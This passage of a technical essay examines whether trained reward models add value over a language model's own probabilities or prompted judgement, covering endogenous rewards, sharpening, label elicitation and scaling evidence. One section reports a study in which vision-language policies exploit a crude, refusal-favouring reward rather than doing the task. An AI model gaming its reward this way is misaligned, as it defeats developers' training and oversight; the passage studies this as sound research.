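$$\hat r(s_h,a_h) = f(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}), \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(f(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

This subtraction is called the inverse soft Bellman operator. When we add up the rewards over a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi(y\mid x) + V(x).$$

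Suppose someone asks when the detour in the bridge story begins, and the model answers in two tokens. For simplicity, we set $\alpha = 1$ and give the model two options for the first token, "In" (logit 2) and "Next" (logit 0). After "In", the options are "May" (logit 1.5) and "June" (logit 0.5).

| Token | Logit | Value of the next state | Endogenous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In" | 2.0 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
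| "May" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| "June", in place of "May" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

"In May" gets 1.69 and "In June" gets 0.69. The one-point difference is the logarithm of the model's odds for "May" over "June", which are 73 to 27.

Next-token training determines how the rewards for whole answers compare, but not how the reward is divided among the tokens. If we add 3 to both logits after "In", the reward for "In" falls to −2.81 and the reward for "May" rises to 4.5. Every probability stays the same, so training doesn't determine this constant.

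### Is likely text good text?

The argument depends most on its premise about the writers, which Pan and colleagues describe as an assumption that the training data consist of near-optimal expert demonstrations. This is plausible for carefully written summaries but not for text collected from the internet, where a popular mistake can appear more often than its correction and would then have the higher endogenous reward.

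The reward also favours short answers, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole. If each token has a probability of one half, a 10-token summary of the bridge story has a log-probability of −6.9 and a 40-token summary has −27.7. The short one wins by 21 points even if it leaves out the vote and the detour. (The theory avoids this by assuming that all answers have the same length.)

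Li and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward predicts an expert's preferences well if the model matches the expert closely. If the model's log-probability for every token is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then for answers of $H$ tokens the predicted probability that the expert prefers one answer to another is off by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 500 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token gives a bound of 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0004 for every token in every context, including very rare ones.

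*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the relation between probabilities and soft Q-values to explain why a language model might contain neurons that predict success, but describes the argument as motivation rather than rigorous proof. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the derivation but object that the reward measures how statistically likely a step is, not whether it follows logically, a problem they call mimetic bias. To correct it, they sample several solutions, keep those whose final answers pass a check, and reward the model for staying close to what those solutions have in common. They report accuracy gains of 8.5 to 14.2% over standard endogenous rewards. If the check relies on known answers, though, the method uses information from outside the model.

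### What the benchmark measured

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, where a scorer picks the better of two answers and random guessing is right 50% of the time. They compared this reward with reward models trained on preferences and with the same Qwen model prompted to act as a judge.

| Scorer | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
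| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork 8B, trained | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B, trained | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Prompted judge, one answer at a time | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Prompted judge, two answers together | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |

A scorer with no reward-model training matched the best of the trained ones overall. Its advantage came mainly from chat, and both trained models in the table did better on mathematics and code. (For the untrained scorers, the four subject scores don't average to the overall score, so small differences shouldn't count for much.)

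The result doesn't show that next-token training is enough, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already undergone preference training. Preference training leaves an implicit reward in a model's probabilities, as in DPO, so ranking answers by their probability partly ranks them by those earlier preferences. The benchmark score may therefore reflect judgements that somebody had already paid for. Testing the pretrained model, before any preference training, would separate the effect of next-token training from that of preference training.

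The experiment also used a different score from the one in the theory. Li and colleagues gave earlier tokens more weight, with each token's weight 0.93 times the previous one's, down to a floor of 0.03. In a 500-token answer, the first 49 tokens count about as much as the other 451. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the total depends on the constants that next-token training leaves undetermined. The proof therefore doesn't cover this weighting, though it may work well in practice.

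### What can a model gain from its own probabilities?

Training on the endogenous reward can't add information about which answers are good. It might still help, if the model assigns a high probability to good answers but rarely finds them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. Their self-reward is $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$, which ranks answers exactly as the endogenous reward does. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is

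$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the power is 11, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 2,048 times as likely. Sharpening never changes the order of the answers, so if the base model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, sharpening makes that answer nearly certain.

Sharpening could help because the likeliest answer is hard to find. Choosing the likeliest token at each step can miss it. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings. The other 40% of the time it starts with B, and then it continues the same way 90% of the time. Choosing the likeliest token each time leads to an answer that starts with A and has a probability of 30%, but the likeliest answer starts with B and has a probability of 36%. For long answers, no known efficient method always finds the likeliest one. But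 once sharpening has raised that answer's probability above 50%, choosing the likeliest token at each step is certain to find it.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the likeliest answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 10% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 505, nearly all of it due to the harder half. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this cost, but the proof requires the set of possible policies to have a helpful structure.

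In experiments on mathematics, logic and science questions, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each model and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. It didn't always beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, but it did so on at least one task for every model. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples. They then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers. For one of them, Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on the MATH problems, but by only 2% on easier school problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

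Sharpening sometimes made results worse. When the model was weak, its probabilities predicted correctness poorly. In other cases, the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

With 50 samples, the models almost always produced at least one correct answer. Some of this is luck, since several tasks offered only two or four options. Where it wasn't luck, a scorer better than the model's own probabilities could have raised accuracy much further. Choosing the most common final answer was usually more accurate than choosing the most likely text.

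### Training on the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward provably improves on the base model. They show that the trained policy's shortfall from the expert is at most proportional to $H\varepsilon$, and the base model's is at most proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$. But both are upper limits, so the base model's higher limit doesn't prove that it is worse. The policy in the theorem always gives the most likely answer, so in practice the theorem is about full sharpening. Li and colleagues observe that repeating the process then gains nothing.

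Their training run raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Each token's weight in the reward was 5% lower than the previous token's, with no minimum, so the first 60 tokens carried about 95% of the weight in solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. Such a reward probably couldn't check a final answer. In the example Li and colleagues print, the untrained model drifts into nonsense and computer code, while the trained one stays on the problem. Much of the gain may come from more coherent writing. The researchers didn't train on any other reward for comparison.

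Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried the idea on open-ended writing, where no program can check the result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing samples, then used the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as the reward. On LongBench-Write, where a language model judges long texts, the score rose from 83.1 to 84.5. On a test of continuing stories and similar texts, it fell from 85.8 to 84.7. The policy drifted towards predictable, formulaic text, which Wang and colleagues call triviality bias. This is to be expected mathematically, because at any single step the policy with the highest expected reward always picks the most likely token.

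Their correction adds a second term to each token's reward:

$$r(a\mid s) = \log\pi_s(a\mid s) + k\,\big(1-\pi_s(a\mid s)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the model after fine-tuning, $\pi_b$ is the same model before it, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. The logarithm is large for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The factor in front removes most of the bonus from tokens that are nearly certain. With $\lambda = 1$, it leaves 1% of the bonus for a token with probability 0.99 and 80% for a token with probability 0.2. The corrected reward raised the two scores to 86.3 and 86.4.

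This method uses no judge or comparisons during training, but it does use demonstrations. Half of the writing samples went into fine-tuning, and the other half supplied reference texts that the policy's answers competed against. The correction adjusts the base model's own preferences by the difference that those samples made. The method therefore still needs labels, but it shifts spending from comparisons to demonstrations.

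### Asking the model for a verdict

With a prompted judge, the developer shows the base model a summary and asks whether it is good, rather than measuring how likely the model is to write it. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case of the endogenous reward, in which the answer is the single token "Yes". The assumption about near-optimal text then applies to the judgements in the training text rather than to the summaries. This is much easier to believe, because people can recognise good writing more often than they produce it, and they write reviews, corrections and marks as well as first drafts. The model can therefore assign a high probability to "Yes" for an excellent summary that it would almost never write.

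A developer can use a judge directly in reinforcement learning, without training a reward model, by asking it for a score from 1 to 10 and averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the reward is 7.1. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, direct scoring worked better than a reward model trained on the judge's comparisons. One likely reason is that the judge evaluates each new rollout itself, whereas the reward model has learned only from comparisons of earlier rollouts.

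That paper also reports that AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. A policy trained on AI feedback beat a supervised fine-tuned baseline even when the labeller was the same checkpoint the policy started from. This result is better evidence for hidden knowledge than a benchmark score, because no larger model supplied the judgements, but it doesn't show what human comparisons would have added.

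On RM-Bench, the prompted judges were clearly worse than the best trained reward models of similar size. This was a weak test of prompted judging, because the prompts allowed only "YES", "NO" or a number, with no room for reasoning. In the more recent story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, training the judge gave a large advantage when the judge answered immediately, but when it reasoned first, the advantage didn't last to the end of the run.

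### Finding labels without labellers

If a model has learned what makes one summary better than another, its judgements of different pairs should be consistent with each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to produce a set of labels without human judgement. A set has high mutual predictability if the model can predict each label from all the others.

In the version for large datasets, the search goes as follows.

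1. The pretrained model labels every example, and the procedure resolves contradictions by keeping the most probable consistent labels. (One summary can't be both better and worse than another.)
2. It divides the examples into several parts, keeping those that could contradict one another together.
3. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part it hasn't seen.
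4. It resolves contradictions again, merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats from the second step.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of summaries. If the model can predict each label from the others with probability 0.9, the log-probabilities add up to −105. If it finds no pattern in the labels and predicts each with probability 0.6, the total is −511. The search therefore moves towards labels that follow one rule, which may be better than the rule behind the model's inconsistent first guesses.

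*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why this can work. A network large enough to fit any set of labels needs a criterion for choosing between sets. Coherence provides one by favouring labels that have a short description given what the pretrained model already knows. The paper says that this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on true labels, using only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model. It calls the full procedure semi-supervised because the supervision comes from the pretraining data.

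A developer can train a reward model on labels found this way, so the method replaces the labellers, not the reward model. With five parts and three repetitions, the search takes about as much compute as 16 training runs on the full set. At the prices used earlier for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 100,000 comparisons, the search costs under $400, while human labels cost at least $50,000.

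Coherence alone doesn't determine which rule to follow. "The longer summary is better" is a coherent rule, and reversing every label in a good set also gives a coherent set. The method picks out the intended rule because the model associates that rule with the word "better". It therefore fails when the intended concept isn't salient, meaning that the model doesn't readily apply it to the examples. For example, a bus driver may want every summary of local news to begin with road closures. The model can understand this rule, but nothing in a set of unlabelled summaries would lead the search to it.

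### Labels that teach and labels that specify

The bus driver's case suggests that preference labels provide two kinds of information. Some help the model tell good summaries from bad ones, for example by marking a summary with the wrong month as worse. Others only specify whose preferences to apply. In the original bridge example, a driver prefers the summary with the detour, while a local historian may prefer the one about the bridge's past. A model that can judge both qualities expertly may still need a label to identify which reader the summary is for.

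Pretraining can supply much of what a reward model needs to learn. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that developers build reward models from language models because these already have the necessary understanding of meaning. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on a large amount of unlabelled data before training it on labelled comparisons. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that their large reward models recovered more of the gap after training on the text of the answers without the preferences.

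Specifying is different, because the missing fact is about the developer's purpose and may not be in the training text at all. It can nevertheless take very few labels. Suppose that the base model already knows how to apply many standards, and that what it knows about the situation gives the intended one a probability $p$. If each label agrees with the intended standard with probability $q$, the number of comparisons needed to pick it out is at least roughly

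$$n \approx \frac{\log_2(1/p)}{1 - H(q)}, \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

With labels that are right 72% of the time, this gives about 70 comparisons for 1,000 equally plausible standards and about 140 for a million. The estimate assumes the pairs are chosen so that the standards disagree on them, so a real project would need more comparisons, but still far fewer than the tens of thousands in a typical preference dataset.

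The number falls as the base model gets better at guessing what people in a given situation want, because $p$ rises. It reaches zero only if $p$ is one. $p$ may be close to one for widely shared preferences, such as a preference for correct dates, but it won't be for a particular company's house style or a question on which people disagree.

A written description can partly specify which answers the model should prefer. Li and colleagues took answers suited to four different fields and gave the scorer a short description of each field in turn. On academic data, the same model's endogenous reward picked the intended answer 77% of the time with the description for academic work, but 32% of the time with the one for literature and art, so changing a few sentences reversed many of the rankings. Even with the right description, accuracy was between 63 and 77%, so either the descriptions omitted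 a good deal or the model misapplied them.

Human labels are also needed to find out where an AI judge differs from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its title with the textbook, describes AI feedback as a stand-in for human choice probabilities and discusses ways to combine many biased AI labels with a few human ones. The number of human labels needed depends on how precisely the developer wants to measure the bias. It takes about 400 human comparisons to estimate how often readers prefer the longer of two summaries with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, regardless of how many AI labels there are or how good the judge is.

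In practice the two jobs are hard to tell apart. Raychev and colleagues' experiment can't show whether their trained judges learned to recognise good stories or only which good stories the gold model scored highly. One could test this by training a judge on a few hundred comparisons and then on many thousands. If the labels mainly specify the gold model's preferences, accuracy should level off early.

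Li and colleagues still see a use for preference data, which they suggest adding to pretraining or fine-tuning to improve the endogenous reward. They also recommend occasional human corrections, because a model that rewards itself may amplify its own biases. If 70 comparisons are enough to specify the desired preferences, a developer might put them in a judge's prompt instead of training a reward model. The reward model's marginal value would then be close to zero, but the developer would still need human labels. Training a reward model could nevertheless save compute, because a prompt with 70 pairs of 500-token answers is 70,000 tokens long, and the judge must attend to all of it for every rollout.

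## Does a trained reward model add less as the base model grows?

If a model learns most of what makes an answer good during pretraining, more pretraining should leave less to learn from preference labels. A reward model trained from a large base model should judge answers only slightly better than the same base model does when prompted, and eventually no better as the base model grows.

The evidence is mixed on whether a trained reward model adds less as the base model grows. In tests of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the advantage of training shrank by more than a third as the base model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters. But in broader tests of preference, the advantage increased with each step from 7 to 14 to 32 billion.

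### How to tell whether the advantage is shrinking

Let $A_{\text{trained}}(N)$ be the accuracy of a reward model trained from a base model with $N$ parameters, and $A_{\text{prompted}}(N)$ the accuracy of the same base model used as a prompted judge. There are two natural ways to compare them:

$$D(N) = A_{\text{trained}}(N) - A_{\text{prompted}}(N), \qquad S(N) = \frac{D(N)}{1 - A_{\text{prompted}}(N)}.$$

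$D$ is the accuracy gained by training the prompted judge, and $S$ is the share of its errors that training removes. The two can move in opposite directions. If training raises a small model's accuracy from 60% to 80% and a large model's from 90% to 96%, $D$ falls from 20 points to 6, while $S$ rises from 50% to 60%.

If the reward model becomes redundant at scale, $D$ should fall to zero. But a falling $D$ is weak evidence of redundancy when both judges are close to the highest accuracy that noise in the test labels allows. $D$ is also only a stand-in for the marginal value $V(B)$, since higher accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reliably produce better policies in the story and video experiments. Most of the prompted judges in these studies had already had some preference training, so $D$ usually measures what further training adds.

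### Degrees of quality, and right or wrong

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports an early version of this comparison that used likelihood instead of a prompted judge. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. A preference model (the paper's term for a reward model) was fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. An imitation model was fine-tuned only to write the better answer in each pair, and its average log-probability per token was used to rank answers. This score is close to the endogenous reward, except that the model has first learned from good examples, and averaging removes the built-in advantage of short answers.

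The advantage of preference models over imitation models depended on the task. Preference models did much better when answers differed by degree, as with article summaries, and their lead tended to grow with model size. When answers were either right or wrong, as with Python functions that pass or fail their tests, the lead was small at every size, so scale wasn't the reason preference models added little on these tasks.

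Askell and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an imitation model must either learn only from the very best answers, which limits the data, or also learn from mediocre ones and copy their faults. They also suggest that imitation did so well on code because their models had already been trained on a lot of Python. Cobbe and colleagues had found trained verifiers useful for school mathematics, with thousands of times less training data. It makes sense that training a reward model adds least where the base model has already learned the material well.

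Another of their experiments counts against redundancy at 52 billion parameters. Before training on a task's own comparisons, some models went through an extra stage with millions of public comparisons, taken from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. The large models then did better with only 500 or 5,000 comparisons from the task itself. If the base model had already been able to use everything in those public judgements, the extra stage wouldn't have helped. (Some of the benefit may come from practice at producing a score, which next-token training doesn't provide.)

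A trained reward model can also become less useful because labellers fail to distinguish the better answers. When contractors compared models of different sizes, the ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attribute the plateau to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to work quickly. A reward model trained on such labels would be poor at telling the best answers apart, whatever the base model knew.

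### Does the base model's own judgement improve with size?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. They used base models with no instruction training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged every one of them, and the researchers kept the answers it rated highest. They measured the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If filtering raises the accuracy on a question from $a$ to $a'$, the relative gap for that question is

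$$\frac{a'-a}{1-a},$$

the share of the missing accuracy that filtering recovers.

On mathematics, very small models gained almost nothing from filtering. With some methods of judging, such as written reasoning followed by a score out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Among Qwen2 models, for example, the absolute gap for one-word verdicts fell from 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.4 at 72 billion, while for reasoned yes-or-no verdicts it rose from 1.3 to 2.5.

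A rising relative gap means the untrained judge becomes a stronger alternative to the reward model. But Song and colleagues trained no reward models on labels, so their results don't show whether the untrained judge is catching up with a trained one. They also found that larger models exhaust the benefit of their own judgement about as quickly as smaller ones. When models with 7 to 72 billion parameters learned repeatedly from their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size.

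The researchers also varied the generator and the judge separately. A larger judge helped more with the same generator, but any given judge helped less as the generator grew, because the generator's errors became harder to spot. A developer who enlarges the policy but keeps an old reward model can therefore expect the reward model to help less, even if the base model has learned nothing new about quality.

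On factual questions, self-judgement barely helped models of any size. Qwen2's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 14% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion, but filtering never added as much as a percentage point. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering did nothing for Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters, but it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Checking a completed grid is easy in principle, but it takes reasoning that the smaller models seem to lack.

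In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could recognise a new fact as true before they could produce it, and this gap usually closed with more training. This finding is compatible with the trivia result because the two experiments measured different things. Recognising the right answer helps filtering only if the model sometimes writes that answer, and a model that has barely learned a fact may never do so.

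Davidson and colleagues also found a failure that persisted in larger models. After they changed a fact in the training data, models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. If the detour in the bridge story moved from May to June, a judge with this flaw could approve a summary with either month. A few comparisons marking the old month as worse would supply the missing information, though the experiment didn't test this.

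For writing, where quality is a matter of degree, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained policies without a trained reward model. Instead, a frozen copy of the starting model compared the policy's stories in pairs, using a list of written criteria. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, with half the weight always on the newest. The trained policy's win rate against its starting model rose with model size, from 54.6% (about 30 Elo points) at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% (about 190 points) at 14 billion.

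The judge and the policy increased in size together, so the trend could reflect better judgements or a policy better able to learn from them. Size also wasn't the only factor, since a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.4%. The method still relies on earlier human input, because people wrote the criteria and the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

At 4 billion parameters, training against a fixed list of criteria gave a win rate of 57.5% with absolute scores and 69.6% with pairwise comparisons. A prompted judge can therefore look much weaker than it is if the experimenter asks for the wrong kind of verdict, which would make $D$ too large. Unlike Raychev and colleagues, Motwani and colleagues didn't include a trained reward model in their main comparisons.

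### Trained and prompted judges of the same size

The most direct evidence comes from comparing trained and prompted judges built from the same family of models. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected results on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in step-by-step mathematical solutions. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to reason in writing before choosing between two answers. The table also includes a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B, which *RM-R1* used as a baseline. The differences and shares are calculated from the reported scores.

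| Test | Base family | Prompted | Trained | $D$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 19.9 | 73.5 | 53.6 | 67% |
| ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.5 | 78.3 | 32.8 | 60% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8 | 91.4 | 5.6 | 39% |
| Average of three preference tests | Llama 3.1 70B | 72.8 | 78.8 | 6.0 | 22% |

ProcessBench combines a judge's accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions into one score, so $S$ there is the share of the distance to a perfect score. Both $D$ and $S$ were smaller at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion, as expected if reward models become redundant at scale, but training still raised the score by 33 points at 72 billion.

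That fall is partly due to how badly the smallest judge did. On the easiest set of problems, the prompted 7-billion-parameter model accepted every correct solution but caught only 15.5% of the faulty ones. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models were better prompted judges than the math models, scoring 32.6 at 7 billion parameters and 61.2 at 72 billion. The trained models' lead over them still falls from 41 points to 17, so the trend doesn't depend on choosing a weak prompted judge.

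In *RM-R1*, by contrast, larger models improved more with training, as a percentage of their original scores. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of preference comparisons before and after training. They fitted a straight line to the results for these three sizes and extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters, but trained no models at those sizes.

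Their training may have especially suited larger models, which may make better use of practice in reasoning. The judge first learned to imitate written reasoning from a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3, and reinforcement learning then rewarded verdicts that matched the preference labels. Ordinary reward models, which output only a score, did not reliably improve with size. In the InternLM2 and Skywork series, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters had higher averages than those with 20 or 27 billion, although the two Skywork models came from different base families.

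At 32 billion parameters, however, most of the gain came without the stronger model's reasoning. On RewardBench, reinforcement learning on the labels alone raised the score from 85.8 to 89.5. More detailed instructions for the judge brought it to 90.8, and adding the imitation stage brought it to 91.4.

The breakdown by subject helps to show what the labels taught.

| RewardBench subject | Prompted | Reinforcement learning only | Full training |
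|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.8 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Difficult chat | 74.3 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Safety | 86.8 | 89.7 | 91.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.3 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Full training removed about 65% of the errors on reasoning tasks and 34% of those on difficult chat. It brought no improvement on ordinary chat because the prompted judge was already so accurate there. If the labels had mainly specified whose taste to follow, the largest gains should have been in chat and safety. At this size, then, labels still seem to improve the skill of judging, even on questions with objective answers. But these categories mix factual and subjective comparisons, and the breakdown covers only one model size, so it can't show whether the two kinds of judgement improve with size at different rates.

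### Learning to judge by solving problems

On ProcessBench, some prompted models scored higher than every trained reward model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, scored 83.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5, while the best trained process reward model scored 78.3. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size as QwQ scored 49.3, so QwQ's advantage can't come from its size. Feng and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning on problems where a program rewards correct final answers and no one labels the steps.

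When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was trained on mathematics problems, its ability to find errors in other solutions improved along with its ability to solve problems, and often improved first. On two of the four problem sets, most of the improvement in finding errors came within the first 80 training steps.

This supports the idea that a separate reward model can become redundant, but not that pretraining alone makes it so. The policy learned to judge by training on problems with known answers, which someone had to supply. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reward-model training, because the best trained reward models output scores directly while the reasoning models think at length before giving a verdict. Finding $D$ for a reasoning model would require training QwQ-32B itself as a process reward model and comparing it with the original.

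The link between solving and judging also limits what the model can do by itself. The table uses Feng and colleagues' counts of right and wrong judgements across all four problem sets.

| Judge | Accuracy on problems it can solve | Accuracy on problems it can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |

The weaker model was a poor judge of problems it couldn't solve, which are the ones where a policy most needs help. The reasoning models did much better there, though still worse than on problems they could solve.

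Feng and colleagues then used a trained 72-billion-parameter process reward model to choose among 8 to 64 solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems. Such reward models often did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Selecting solutions by the reasoning model's own judgement consistently improved accuracy, especially with many samples. But on difficult problems, fewer than a tenth of the solutions that model approved were correct.

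That last figure may be better than it sounds. Suppose 2% of the solutions to a hard problem are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Only about 8% of the solutions it accepts are then right, but that is about four times the original proportion.

The existing process reward model failed to beat majority voting, so it added nothing to the stronger policy, but a new one trained from that policy might still help. The existing one came from an older, weaker mathematical model, and Song and colleagues' cross-checks suggest that any fixed judge loses value as the generator improves.

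### Large policies still learn from bad rewards

One might expect a larger policy to know what its developer wants and do it even when the reward is crude. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models that read both images and text to test how much the reward matters. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

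The crude reward came from a program that scored only the form of the output and strongly encouraged refusal. The better reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A prompted model with 235 billion parameters then judged how many answers exploited the reward without doing the task properly.

| Policy size | Crude reward | Better reward | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 17.1 |
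| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 16.6 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 4.6 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 6.4 |

Larger policies exploited both rewards less and gained less from the better one, so size partly made up for the crude reward. But at 32 billion parameters, the policy trained on the crude reward still did worse than its starting point in 54.9% of comparisons, against 26.4% with the better reward. On the judge's ten-point scale, the better reward's average advantage fell only from 1.19 points at 2 billion parameters to 0.86 at 32 billion.

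Both rewards were rules, so the experiment shows that a 32-billion-parameter policy still needs a good reward, but not that a trained model has to supply it. Yao and colleagues also tried adding a reward for mentioning visual evidence. When a keyword check supplied this reward, exploitation rose by 2 to 3 points at every size. When a prompted 235-billion-parameter judge supplied it on a different task, chart reading, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, the same model did the final evaluation, which favours the policy trained on its verdicts.

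### Does verification matter more as compute grows?

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related question about compute. Its theorem compares training on an expert's correct solutions with training on the model's own solutions, each given a reward. A policy may write up to $H$ tokens and earns one point for every token left once it reaches the right answer, so solving a problem after 300 of 1,000 tokens earns about 700 points.

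In the worst case, any method that only imitates $n$ expert solutions falls short of the expert by at least about $H/\sqrt{n}$. A simple method that uses $n$ of the model's own solutions and their rewards falls short by at most about $H/n$. It fits verifiers to the rewards, keeps all those that fit nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy whose lowest score across them is highest. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the shortfall from imitation grows like $\sqrt{H}$, while the shortfall of the reward-based method stays roughly constant.

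Going from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens with 16 times as much data therefore multiplies the guaranteed gap by four, while the maximum reward grows sixteenfold. Ignoring constants, the gap falls from 3.2% to 0.8% of the maximum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a growing advantage in relative terms.

The result depends on two properties of the base model. Its solutions to a problem must vary a lot, for example in length, which makes an expert drawn from them hard to imitate. It must also have a reasonable chance of writing a solution clearly better than its average, so that a reward can single it out. If larger base models solved each problem in nearly the same way every time, imitation would be enough. Setlur and colleagues believe modern models rarely do this, and report that the models they examined had both properties. In their experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the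 advantage of using rewards grew with the number of tokens allowed.

"Verifier" here includes a program that returns one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so the theorem supports having a reward signal rather than training a reward model. Imitation may also require checking answers. In one experiment, the researchers obtained the expert solutions by sampling from the base model until it produced a correct one.

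### The pattern by type of task

| Type of task | Change as models grow | Largest size in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking degrees of quality | Trained model's lead over likelihood tended to grow | 52B |
| Mixed preference tests | Trained judge's relative gain over a prompted one grew | 32B |
| Finding errors in mathematics | Trained judge's lead over a prompted one shrank | 72B |
| Recalling facts | Self-judgement added almost nothing at any size; no trained reward model tested | 72B |
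| Deciding when to refuse | Better reward mattered less, but still helped | 32B |

The case that trained reward models become redundant is strongest in mathematics, apparently because models can learn to judge solutions by learning to solve problems. Summaries have no answer key to learn from, and on preference tests the gains from training judges haven't yet disappeared.

The largest matched comparison between a trained and a prompted judge used models with 72 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues' largest policy had 32 billion. Extending the mathematical trend beyond that range is mostly guesswork. A straight line through the two Qwen2.5-Math differences, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches zero at about 3 trillion parameters, but the same calculation with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models as the prompted judges gives about 400 billion.

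## Can a program, or the policy judging itself, replace the reward model?

A model trained to solve math problems, with a program checking its final answers, can also learn to judge solutions. If a program can supply the reward, or the policy can learn to supply it, the developer may not need a separate reward model.

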